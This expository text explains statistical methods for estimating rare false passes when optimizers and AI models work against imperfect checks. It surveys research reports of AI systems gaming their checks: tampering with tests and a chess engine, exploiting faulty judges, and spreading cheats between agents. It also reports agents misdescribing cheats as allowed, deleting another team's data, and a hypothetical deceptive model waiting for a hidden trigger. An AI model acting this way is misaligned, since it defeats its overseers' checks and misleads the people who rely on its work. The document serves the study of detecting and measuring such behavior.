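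Extrapolation and mechanistic estimation can fail even when the event happens on every input. For example, a network might compute a 30-bit hash of its input, h(x), in its early layers and pass the result forward together with x. Its later layers then compute h(x) again and raise an alarm if the two results are equal, which they always are.

An estimator that works layer by layer may keep only the averages and covariances of the activations. The output of a good hash is almost uncorrelated with its input, so these statistics don't show that the first result came from x. The estimator then treats the second result as a new random number and gives the alarm a probability of 2⁻³⁰, or about one in a billion. This is the same mistake as multiplying the error rates of sensors whose errors have a common cause. Keeping a few more cumulants wouldn't help if the connection involves many bits at once.

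Running the network once would expose this mistake. But if the repeated computation mattered only after a one-in-a-billion trigger, ordinary samples wouldn't reveal it. To avoid the mistake in general, an estimator has to detect when two distant parts of a network compute the same thing.

The accuracy of the check that decides what counts as an error also limits the accuracy of the estimate. If a language model judges the results and wrongly flags one ordinary response in 100,000, plain sampling can't give a rate much below one in 100,000, however many responses it uses. A person can review the flagged cases and remove the false alarms. Errors that the judge misses are harder to correct for, because they aren't among the flagged cases.

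### Choosing a method

Plain sampling makes the fewest assumptions, so it is the best choice whenever the budget allows. An owner who only needs to know that fewer than one plan in 1,000 is a false pass can draw 3,000 random plans, audit the ones that pass, and stop if none is false.

For rarer errors, the choice of method depends on what one can observe and control. Importance sampling requires a way to make the errors common and the probability of each result under both distributions, which is easy to calculate for a language model if one has its weights. Splitting doesn't require knowing in advance where the errors are, but it does require a graded score and a way to vary a plan slightly. In the vault, the score might be the number of sensors a plan fools, but three sensors give only three levels, and the step from two to three could still be very improbable.

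If repeated searches find no errors, activation extrapolation or mechanistic estimation may be the only ways to estimate the error rate. Both require access to the network's internals and a mathematical definition of the error. A false pass is hard to define mathematically because whether the diamond is really there isn't a property of the predictor's output. The resulting estimate also depends on assumptions, so one can't use it as an upper bound.

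The choice of method also depends on the number of events. Training a new copy of a model for each event is worthwhile only if the events are very rare. Recombining activations is less accurate but can use one set of samples for hundreds of events.

If underestimating a risk would be much worse than overestimating it, a method that tends to overestimate may be preferable. This tendency has to be measured on similar problems, because a method that overestimates the probability of single tokens may not overestimate the probability of false passes.

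Any of these methods can be tested first on a more common version of the error. For example, an owner could use plain sampling to estimate how often random plans fool one camera, perhaps one in 10,000, and then check whether the method gives the same answer with much less computation. Agreement is encouraging but not conclusive, because the rarest errors may have a different cause. It is therefore worth using two methods with different weaknesses, such as a search and an extrapolation. If their estimates differ by a factor of 1,000, it is safer to plan for the higher one until someone can explain the difference.

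## Estimating the error rate for plans that an optimizer chose

The methods in the previous section estimate P(F), the rate of false passes among natural plans. An optimizer's owner needs Q(F), the rate among the plans the optimizer returns. The owner can estimate Q(F) by auditing the optimizer's own plans, by reweighting a sample of natural plans, by multiplying P(F) by the largest multiplier the search allows, or by auditing weaker searches and extrapolating.

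### Treating the optimizer as a sampler

An optimizer that runs on a random task and returns one plan draws that plan from Q. We can therefore ignore the natural distribution and apply the methods for fixed distributions to the optimizer's plans. If 300 of them contain no false pass, Q(F) is below 1% with 95% confidence, however the search works. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) similarly treats a red team, a group that tries to make a system fail, as a process that produces inputs, and asks how likely that process is to cause a failure even if it has caused none yet.

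This approach requires running the optimizer at full strength, on tasks like those it will be used for, and auditing its plans before anyone carries them out for real. The optimizer also has to behave the same way in tests as in use.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried this on OpenAI's chat models. They took real conversations with one model, cut each off after a user's message, and had the next model write the reply. A third model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior. Across 60 forecasts for three releases, the predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The models suspected a test about as rarely in the simulated conversations as in real ones.

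For the latest release, GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no more accurate on average than assuming no change from the previous model. They were more accurate than that assumption in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", a way of earning reward by unwanted behavior that first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2.

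They traced their largest errors mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as tools that responded differently. Changes in what users asked mattered less. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Testing a planner in a simulator has the same problem, because the planner can't exploit a sensor fault that the simulator leaves out.

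### Reweighting natural plans

Importance sampling can also start from natural plans and use weights to correct for the optimizer:

Q(F) ≈ (1/N) × Σ Q(x)/P(x), summed over the false passes x among N natural plans.

For best-of-n, a plan at rank u has weight n·uⁿ⁻¹, so we can estimate the result of a search without running it. Suppose the owner draws 100,000 natural plans and wants the error rate of best-of-1,000. The top 500 plans carry more than 99% of the weight, so it is enough to audit those. Because the weights are uneven, the estimate is about as precise as one from auditing 200 actual winners. For best-of-10,000, the same sample of 100,000 plans gives an estimate only about as precise as one from 20 winners.

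This estimate is correct on average because best-of-n returns only natural plans. But if one natural plan in a million is a false pass, a sample of 100,000 has a 90% chance of containing no false passes, in which case the estimate is zero for every n.

Stronger optimization requires larger samples. If training has moved a model 10 nats from its starting point, a typical output of the trained model is about 22,000 times as probable as it was before training, so it takes roughly that many natural samples to find one like it. For a guided search, we usually can't calculate the weights, because we would need the probability that the whole search ends at a particular plan.

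### Using the largest multiplier

If optimization makes no plan more than M times as probable, Q(F) is at most M × P(F). M is n for best-of-n and 1/q for a quantilizer. We can use this bound without running the optimizer or knowing how errors score, but we need an upper limit on P(F), and most of the methods in the previous section give only an estimate.

Plain sampling gives an upper limit, but it requires many samples. To show that best-of-1,000 returns a false pass less than 1% of the time, we need P(F) to be below one in 100,000, which takes 300,000 natural plans without a false pass. Running best-of-1,000 300 times uses just as many plans, but we only have to audit the 300 winners. The bound is most useful when running the optimizer is unsafe, or when someone can calculate P(F), as with the Carmichael numbers. M is generally unknown for guided searches.

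### Auditing weaker searches

Suppose one natural plan in a million fools the sensor, and such a plan always scores higher than those that don't. A search that draws n plans and returns the highest-scoring one then returns a plan that fools the sensor with probability 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ.

| Plans per search (n) | False winners | Expected errors in 300 audits | Chance that 300 audits find none |
|---|---|---|---|
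| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.3 | 74% |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 3 | 5% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 29 | about 10⁻¹³ |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 190 | about 10⁻¹³⁰ |

An owner who intends to search a million plans at a time might first audit 300 winners from searches of 1,000 plans each, which take much less computation. About three times in four, this audit will find no errors, even though 63% of the winners from the full searches will be false.

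Searching k times as many plans raises the error rate at most k-fold. To see why, we can divide a million plans into 1,000 batches of 1,000. The best plan overall is also the best in its batch, so it can be false only if at least one batch has a false winner. If r is the error rate for one batch, the rate for k batches is at most 1 − (1 − r)ᵏ, which is a slightly tighter bound than kr.

After 300 audits without an error, however, the owner knows only that r is probably below 1%. Multiplying that limit by 1,000 gives 1,000%, and the tighter formula gives 99.996%, so neither bound is useful in practice. The tighter formula does give the correct 63% with the true r of 0.1%, but the owner can't tell from 300 audits whether r is 0.1% or 0.0001%. At the lower rate, the full search would return a false winner at most 0.1% of the time.

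To show this way that the full search errs less than 1% of the time, the owner would have to establish that r is below 0.001%, which takes 300,000 audits without an error. Auditing 300 winners of the full search without finding an error would show the same thing. Both methods require drawing 300 million plans, but the weaker search needs a thousand times as many audits.

If the full search is too dangerous to run, the owner can strengthen it in steps and audit the chosen plans at each step. In this example, the errors would probably appear at n = 10,000 and certainly by n = 100,000. An error rate of 9.5% at n = 100,000 implies a rate of at most 63% at a million. The true rate could be lower in other cases, because the optimizer may not always choose a plan that fools the sensor, even when the search includes one.

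The k-fold bound holds only for independent draws. In the earlier example of exponential reweighting, halving the KL penalty made an error about 15,000 times as common. A guided search can also begin to worsen the results, as in the two-room task, so a trend fitted to its early rounds may be wrong about the direction of later changes.

### Extrapolating from errors that are common enough to count

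Extrapolation works better if the weaker searches already produce errors. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who repeat a harmful request in different forms until a model complies. Each request has its own probability of success per attempt. If these probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, the fraction of requests that have not succeeded after N attempts falls roughly as N^(−α), where α depends on how many of the probabilities are close to 0.

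For example, if 60% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and α is 0.4, about 84% should succeed within 1,000. Using 100 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues predicted the success rate after 1,000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack did worse than another on the first attempt but better by the fifteenth. They warn that a fit applies only to the requests, attack, model and judge that produced it.

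Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, estimate how often a model complies with harmful requests by using a copy of it that rarely refuses them. They mix the two models' scores for each next token in different proportions, measure how often the mixtures comply, and extrapolate to the original model. For compliance rates below 50%, the logarithm of the rate was roughly linear in the mixing proportion. They used this relationship to predict which requests would succeed at least once in 100,000 attempts, and matched plain sampling with up to 30 times fewer responses. They caution that the relationship may not hold elsewhere.

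Exponential reweighting produces a similar line, because an error's log odds rise linearly with the strength b. An owner who can count errors at several strengths can extend the line to estimate the error rate at others. But a rarer error with a higher score has a steeper line. Suppose such an error has a natural probability of 10⁻²⁰ and scores 2 points above all other plans. At a penalty of β = 0.05, it makes up 0.2% of the results, and an owner who audits 300 of them misses it half the time. At β = 0.04, it makes up 98% of the results.

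### Forecasts from extreme value theory

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a few hundred test queries to forecast the worst result among the many thousands of queries a model may receive in use. For each test query, they measure the probability that a randomly sampled reply shows the unwanted behavior. This probability shows how close the query came to causing a failure, even if none of the replies was bad.

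Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, describes the few types of tail that very large samples tend to have. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p to a score of −ln(−ln p) and assume a Gumbel tail. Under this assumption, the logarithm of the fraction of queries above a given score falls in a straight line at high scores. They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to higher scores.

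Suppose the best query in 100 causes the behavior with probability 10⁻⁸, and the best in 1,000 with probability 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved, and under the Gumbel assumption it halves again with every tenfold increase in the number of queries. The best query in 10,000 would have a probability of 1%, and the best in 100,000 a probability of 10%. A test of 1,000 queries would probably produce no failures, but the probabilities measured in it would be enough to predict failures in a larger set.

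The main tests used queries about how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The Gumbel method's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Some misses were far larger, so the average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method.

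In another test, they forecast which of two models would find the more effective query for a given budget, when one model wrote better queries and the other wrote more of them. The forecast was right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the more common answer. When the two results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecast was right 79% of the time.

The owner could use the same method to estimate how often an optimizer fails across tasks. For each bug in a sample, the owner would measure the probability that the optimizer returns a false patch, then forecast the highest such probability in a much larger set of bugs.

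### Why more queries are not a stronger search

These forecasts assume that the later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. That holds for a search that draws plans independently and keeps the best, but not for a guided search, which can go much further into the tail with the same number of evaluations. As calculated earlier, repeatedly keeping the best tenth of the plans could reach the top billionth after 2,700 evaluations. A forecast for n = 2,700 would greatly underestimate how far that search could go. There may be no correct n, because the search can put together plans of a kind that the original distribution almost never produces.

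Jones and colleagues say that they tested only larger numbers of queries, not changes in their distribution, and that real adversaries may adapt to the model. They also point out that an optimizer can find failures too rare to occur in ordinary use, so a successful attack doesn't by itself show that the natural failure rate is high.

Later tests found that such forecasts can be too low. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, used real user prompts that had been marked as toxic, and forecast the highest probability, across prompts, that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models tested, which had 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast for 2,050 prompts, based on 250 others, was about one-sixtieth of the actual value.

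Schwarzer and Niekum divide the forecast's error by source. Random variation in the ten highest scores tends to make the forecast too high. A tail that isn't quite straight can make it too high or too low. A rare kind of query missing from the test set makes it too low, possibly by a lot.

Schwarzer and Niekum created this last problem deliberately in a game where users try to extract a secret password from a model. A gradient-guided search produced 0.32% of the prompts, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these, while a set of 891 usually contained at least one. When the test set came only from the mildest type of prompt and the later set came from the other types, the average squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83, so the typical error roughly doubled. They also prove that two distributions can be arbitrarily close in KL divergence and still have arbitrarily different worst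 cases if the number of queries is large enough.

Dorman and colleagues suggest combining these forecasts with more accurate estimates for each prompt. Angell and colleagues did this for 309 harmful requests, each in 25 paraphrases. They used a random 30% of the paraphrases to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. This was a fairly easy test, because both groups included paraphrases of the same requests and the second group was only about twice as large as the first. Even ordinary paraphrasing could greatly change the rate of harmful replies. For one request to a Qwen model, the estimated rate was zero for the original wording and 14% for the worst paraphrase.

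### Triggers that no test distribution contains

All of these methods need a distribution to estimate over, and a system may fail only on an input that nobody can include in that distribution. In Christiano's example, an AI system behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048. A random prime of the right length has about a one in 10³⁰⁵ chance of being a factor. An estimator could report this probability correctly, and training the system to reduce it would have almost no effect, but the probability would become 1 on the day someone factored the number.

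ARC wants to estimate tiny probabilities because they can rise sharply when the distribution changes. In his 2025 talk *Low Probability Estimation*, ARC's Jacob Hilton suggests two ways to construct a suitable distribution. His example is a model that misbehaves once it believes the year is 2032. Fake newspaper articles from 2032 might not convince it, because a tester doesn't know details such as who will be president. The tester could fill in these details at random, so that some combination might be convincing.

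If three such details have 1,000 possible values each and only one combination works, that combination will appear once in a billion articles. Sampling would miss it, but an estimator might find the three places in the network that check these details and calculate how often all three checks succeed. It could validly multiply the three probabilities because the tester chose the details independently.

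Hilton also suggests describing the inputs without producing them. A tester could specify all inputs whose hash begins with a long string of zeros, even though nobody can find one, and an estimator might be able to use that description. Similarly, a tester who suspected the RSA trigger could specify all pairs of numbers whose product is RSA-2048.

Both suggestions require testers to guess what kind of trigger to look for. ARC acknowledges that a deceptive system might choose a puzzle it expects someone to solve, or rely on its own prediction of the future. If the testers don't know about the trigger or can't construct it, their estimate won't reveal the danger. ARC says we should understand the inputs "as well as the AI system" does, and include any input that the system expects to see, but ARC has no method for doing this.

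### Training against the estimate

ARC wants to use probability estimates in training as well as to measure risk. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a scheme in which one process searches for input distributions where the estimated probability of catastrophe is high, while training changes the model to lower that estimate. Wu and Hilton explain that this generalizes adversarial training, because it doesn't require an input that causes a failure.

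Training can lower the estimate by making it wrong. The estimator that treated two copies of a hash as independent assigned a probability of one in a billion to an event that always happened. Training against that estimator would favor models whose misbehavior is obscured by a similar calculation. ARC's guarantees don't rule this out, because they hold on average over random networks, not networks selected by training. The gap between P and Q is the same problem for plans.

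Schwarzer and Niekum saw a related problem when they trained a model to make its worst failures easier to forecast. In one version, forecasts became more accurate, but the highest probability of revealing the password rose from about 11% to more than 50%. They prevented this by blocking updates that would raise a prompt's risk score. They also checked the trained models with measurements not used in training. In 8,064 longer replies, one of the original models revealed the password 388 times, while its trained version never did.

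ARC considers an extreme case in which training tries many random networks and keeps one whose average output is unusually far from what its structure would suggest. Nothing in the finished network explains the difference, because selection produced it. ARC proposes a second program that monitors training and gives the estimator information about the selection. The estimator would have to use this information without being able to check it.

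The alternative is to give the estimator more time, by a factor equal to the number of bits needed to describe the network. A search over every setting of b bits can find a network whose average is roughly √b times further from the expected value than it would be by chance, and correcting for this takes about b times as much computation. ARC doesn't expect that to be practical for real networks. Watching the training might only double the computation needed for training, but nobody has shown that this works for a realistic model.

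### When the model knows more than the estimator

A model may also contain information that a plan is harmful when the program that checks for harm does not detect it. Even an exact estimate of how often the check raises an alarm would then miss the harm. ARC sets this problem aside in its work on estimation and hopes to solve it separately.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants its estimates to use any information that the model itself could use to cause harm deliberately. It considers estimates that are correct in every case computationally infeasible. In its 2026 agenda, ARC proposes to collect this information during training. Whenever the model learned a fact, the estimator would receive it too, so the estimate would still account for a plan that relied on an unfamiliar chemical reaction. Cryptography suggests that extracting all such facts from a finished model could be infeasible,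 because it may be possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs.

The estimator can use samples to learn facts about nature, such as how often people ask for help with homework, unless someone has deliberately poisoned the data. But it must not assume that a model's untested behavior resembles its tested behavior, because training may have optimized the model to fool us. If a model outputs 1 on 100 test inputs, plain sampling suggests that it always does. An estimator of the kind ARC wants would count only those 100 cases, unless it found a reason in the network for the model to output 1 on other inputs too.

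This gives a principled reason for treating models differently from nature, but the distinction is less clear for an agent that browses the web or chooses its own experiments, because it influences which inputs it sees. This reason also doesn't solve the RSA problem. The date when someone will factor the number is a fact about the world, but we can't learn it from past samples, and the model's own prediction is hidden in its parameters. ARC says recovering such a prediction is closely related to the original problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which remains unsolved.

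It is also unclear what it would mean for an estimator to have as much information as a model. A model that plans to act on a signal must encode some expectation of seeing it. But a model that misbehaves by accident may contain no information about how often it will do so, just as it may contain none about correlations that exist only in the prompts people write. According to the 2026 statement, ARC has spent very little time on realistic input distributions and doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to find structure in a network and use it in an estimate. The statement says that continued failure to find such an example would be "a huge red flag".

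## How often AI systems have exploited faulty checks in practice

Most early reports of a search exploiting a faulty check are anecdotes in which someone noticed a strange result and fixed the check, without measuring how common such results were before the search. More recently, researchers have built tasks with known flaws, which lets them count false passes before and after training.

### A robot hand and some simulated creatures

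In one well-known case, the sensor was a human rater. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots by asking people which of two short clips showed better behavior and training a reward model on their answers. The raters saw less than 1% of what the robots did. In a blog post, OpenAI described a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The developers then added lines to the scene to help raters judge depth. OpenAI didn't report how often the illusion occurred, before or after training. A hand that covers part of the object may already look closer to grasping it, in which case training would have rewarded partial steps toward the illusion.

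*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects anecdotes about evolutionary search, which repeatedly keeps the highest-scoring candidates and varies them. The sensor is often a physics simulator. One simulator used a simple approximation that worked well for typical motion but accumulated errors when body parts moved fast. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts rapidly, and the errors drove them through the water at impossible speeds. Another simulator took longer time steps for creatures with fewer cells. Evolution produced tiny creatures that sank into the ground between steps, and the force that pushed them back out also moved them along.

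Both simulators were accurate for ordinary motion, so a test on random creatures might have found no errors. These are extremal failures of the kind Manheim and Garrabrant describe. They were easy to notice because the creatures moved in ways no real animal could, so anecdotes like these probably overrepresent errors that look absurd.

### Loose numerical checks in mathematics

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, uses a language model to rewrite a program repeatedly and keeps the versions whose output scores best on a check written by mathematicians. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports a "cheating phenomenon" in which the system exploited loopholes instead of solving the problem. Some checks relied on cheap language models that gave unreliable answers. Others tested a condition at a limited number of points, although it had to hold everywhere.

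Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the check evaluates it only at multiples of 1/1,000. The function cos(2000πx) passes because it equals 1 at all of those points, even though it equals −1 halfway between them. Drawing smooth functions at random would hardly ever produce one like this, but a search may find one if such functions score better than valid ones.

A safety margin solves this problem. Every point is within 1/2,000 of a test point, so if the function's slope is never steeper than L, its value can't drop by more than L/2,000 from the nearest test point. Requiring a value of at least L/2,000 at every test point therefore guarantees that the function is never negative. For the cosine, L is 2000π, so the required value is about 3.14, and the function fails the test.

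Terence Tao, one of the mathematicians who worked with AlphaEvolve, gave a similar example on his blog. A check treated distances as equal if they agreed to high numerical precision. AlphaEvolve put many points in almost the same place, so different distances passed as equal. Tao wrote that designing checks the system couldn't exploit took considerable human effort. He suggested using exact arithmetic, or interval arithmetic, which keeps track of rounding errors, and scoring uncertain results by their worst case.

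In a later project, *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), AlphaEvolve again proposes only the construction, and a separate program calculates the score. In an introductory example about packing circles, AlphaEvolve chooses the centers. The check rejects malformed output, computes the radius itself, and can subtract a penalty for numerical instability. The mathematicians audit the results by treating them as conjectures and trying to prove them, so a false pass wastes time but shouldn't produce a false theorem.

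### Training against a check that stays the same

If a system only draws independent attempts and stops at the first one that passes, allowing more attempts shouldn't change the share of passes that are false for a given task. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) reaches the same conclusion for coding tasks with imperfect tests. False passes set a maximum accuracy that more samples can't raise.

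Training can change the share of passing answers that are wrong. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, trained a language model against a fixed check that accepted some wrong answers. The share of answers that passed rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. False passes therefore rose from 39% to 97% of all answers. This was only a 2.5-fold increase, but it was close to the largest possible from a starting share of 39%. The ratio of false to true passes rose about 35-fold, from 1.3 to 44.

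The exponential reweighting formula would have kept this ratio constant, because both kinds of pass earn the same reward. But the formula describes the optimum of a penalized objective, and actual training can take a different path. Suppose a model can give one correct answer and one false one, and both pass. The model samples the more common answer more often, so that answer collects more reward and becomes even more common relative to the other. Moya and colleagues derive a general condition for the false share to grow. It includes this effect and a second one, in which changes that favor correct answers over rejected ones also favor false passes.

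They also prove that nobody can detect the problem from the training record alone, because the record would look the same if every accepted answer were correct. When they also trained on correctness labels from audits of some answers, false passes became less common and correct answers more common.

The natural rate was much lower in *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), which gave models an arithmetic puzzle along with the file that tests the solution. A model could pass by solving the puzzle or by altering the files, and the researchers calculated separately whether the model had solved the puzzle. Six of the eight models they trained directly with reinforcement learning never learned to cheat.

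The researchers then trained models to imitate about 15,600 solutions by a stronger model, o4-mini, all of which had passed the test. About 1.2% were false passes, which the filter couldn't remove because it used the same faulty test. After this training, the models still almost never cheated, but reinforcement learning then raised the cheating rate to 96% in one 7-billion-parameter model. The rate stayed near zero in Llama 3.1 8B.

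The proportion of bad examples mattered more than their number, at least for Llama 3.2 3B. Its cheating rate stayed below 20% when roughly 190 of the 15,600 examples were false passes, but eventually reached about 80% when 100 of 2,000 were. To estimate Q(F), an owner therefore needs to check the model's earlier training data as well as the test.

### Predicting which flaw training will find

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small model on mathematics problems with another language model as the only judge. Such judges sometimes accept worthless answers, like a single punctuation mark or a bare claim to be correct. Before training, the researchers measured how often the model wrote each of 14 kinds of worthless answer and how often the judge accepted it. Multiplying the two rates gives c, the natural rate of false passes for that kind of answer.

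These rates were initially too low to matter. Only 19 of the untrained model's 174,760 answers fell into any of the 14 kinds. In a test run against a judge with known weaknesses, five of 76,800 answers did, and the model didn't learn to exploit the judge. In runs where a model did learn a trick, it had first received between 234 and 804 rewards for that trick. A whole run at the untrained model's rate would have produced about eight answers of all 14 kinds combined.

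Lyu and colleagues therefore taught the model to write the worthless answers at controlled rates before reinforcement learning began. In all 12 main runs where the model exploited the judge, it first used the trick with the highest c. Predicting that trick from the judge's error rate alone would have been right in six of the 12 runs, and from how often the model wrote each trick alone in two. The more accurate of two related judges was also more vulnerable, because the tricks it accepted were the ones the model wrote more often. In some runs, the model later switched to a trick that the judge accepted more reliably.

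Models learned to exploit the judges only on hard problems, even though the judges accepted worthless answers just as often on easy ones. The training method compares each answer with others to the same problem, so an accepted trick counts about 2.6 times as much when few other answers pass. As in the earlier comparison of c with t, false passes matter most when true passes are scarce. The evidence comes from one 1.5-billion-parameter model and from tricks the researchers already knew.

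Predicting when cheating will take over requires more than the natural rate. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs on coding problems, each with one of two fixed flaws in the scoring. They defined takeover as the first step at which the model cheated in at least half of its answers. A model that cheated more often at the start sometimes took longer to reach this point. This doesn't contradict Lyu and colleagues, who compared different tricks within the same run.

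Sampling more answers per problem could bring the takeover forward. If one answer in 1,000 is a cheat, a group of 16 answers has a 1.6% chance of including at least one, and a group of 64 has a 6.2% chance. Ordering the problems from easy to hard also brought the takeover forward compared with many other orders, perhaps because correct answers became scarce later in training. Deng and colleagues fitted a simulator to a few smaller runs and used it to choose orders that delayed the takeover by 97% on average. The simulator's typical error in predicting the time of takeover was 11%, compared with 24% for an estimate from five real runs of the same setup.

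A better check helps but may leave some exploitable errors. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a language model graded answers to medical and science questions against lists of criteria. With a cheap grader, the reward rose sharply during training, but scores from a panel of stronger graders rose much less and leveled off. A more expensive grader reduced the problem, but throughout training it still gave new credit for some criteria that the panel judged unmet. The direction of a grader's errors also matters. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), which studied graders of access-control rules, training against a grader that erred toward acceptance gave worse true results than training against an exact grader in every replication.

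*Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, describes an agent that learned during reinforcement learning to fill its output with increasingly complex text, which led a language-model judge to accept wrong results. Adding a check on the style of the output stopped this in follow-up experiments. As with the Go programs, the fix's success is weaker evidence about exploits that a longer search might find.

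### How often coding agents cheat

False passes are easy to count when nobody can pass the task honestly. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) alters coding tasks to make them impossible, so t is zero and every pass is false. Frontier models cheated frequently, and stronger models generally cheated more. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes a similar experiment by Palisade Research, which told models to defeat a chess engine they couldn't beat fairly. OpenAI's o3 tampered with the game in 88% of its runs and never won fairly. An earlier model, o1-preview, tried to tamper in 36% of 123 runs.

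Cheating can also distort measurements on tasks that do have honest solutions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. Counting the cheating attempts as failures gave a time horizon of about 11 hours, but counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The interval was so wide because every attempt at several of the long tasks involved cheating, which left no data for those tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a reliable measure of the model's ability.

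*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers cybersecurity tests in which models had to find a hidden string without breaking certain rules. A language model reviewed each run for cheating, and every model sometimes tried to cheat. The reported cheating rates include failed attempts, so they aren't rates of false passes. Unlike *ImpossibleBench*, AISI found no clear relation between ability and cheating, and it thinks the details of training strongly influence cheating.

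In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Some figures in the table come directly from the tracker, and the others are tracker figures cited in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
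| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The differences between neighboring models may be due to chance, since the interval for Claude Opus 5.5 alone runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance.

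We also need the cheating rate for each scenario, not just the average, to estimate what happens when someone runs an agent many times and keeps a result that passes. If GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% rate applied equally to every scenario, 64 independent runs of any one scenario would have a 40% chance of including a cheat. But if all the cheating happened in one scenario, at a rate of 20%, 64 runs of that scenario would almost certainly include a cheat, while runs of the other 24 would include none. Averaged over all 25 scenarios, the chance of a cheat in 64 runs would then be only 4%.

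Gray Swan's definition of cheating also covers more than false passes. In one of Faisal's examples, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using. A check of the free space would have been correct, but it wouldn't have measured the harm. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra similarly reports fewer misaligned and potentially destructive actions than for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such actions include data loss and unauthorized transactions.

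### When one cheat leads to others

The product rule and the best-of-n formula assume independent attempts, but agents often remember earlier attempts or see each other's work. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had models play ten word games in a row with a memory of earlier games. Models often took several games to discover a planted way to cheat and then almost always used it again, so a test with only one game would have missed much of the cheating.

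Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before any teammate had submitted anything. Among agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. After an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

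If ten agents each have a 33% chance of cheating in the first round, the chance that none cheats is below 2%. Once one agent cheats, a shared record can spread the cheat to the others, much as a guided search spreads a useful variation. Measuring only isolated agents would therefore underestimate the rate for a team.

### From a cheating rate to a false share

The share of passes that are false depends on how often the agent passes honestly as well as how often it cheats, so even an exact cheating rate isn't enough to determine it. Benchmarks with impossible tasks are the extreme case. The agent can't pass those tasks honestly, so every pass is false, however rarely it cheats.

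How often an agent cheats can depend on how it interprets what people want. Unlike a simulated creature, which can't recognize a bug in its simulator, a coding agent can read the tests and may detect a flaw in them. AISI found cases in which a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway. In other cases, the model's written reasoning didn't mention the issue, or the model later described the action as allowed. METR notes that the wording of the task and the prompts in the agent software can affect how often a model cheats. A rate measured with one set of instructions may therefore not hold under another, even if the tests and the model stay the same.

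Counts also leave out cheating that nobody detected. If a monitor flags 5% of runs, makes no false alarms and catches half of all cheats, the true rate is 10%. AISI estimated how much its monitor missed by testing it on cheats that people had found by hand, and it treats its counts as lower bounds. This estimate doesn't account for cheats that both people and the monitor tend to overlook. METR says it could become more worried if visible misbehavior fell sharply, because models might have learned to avoid detection.

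*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants flaws in a widely used set of terminal and coding tasks so that a program can identify cheating without a human or AI judge. The resulting cheating rate applies only to the planted flaws, which may be easier or harder to find than the flaws in an owner's own tests.

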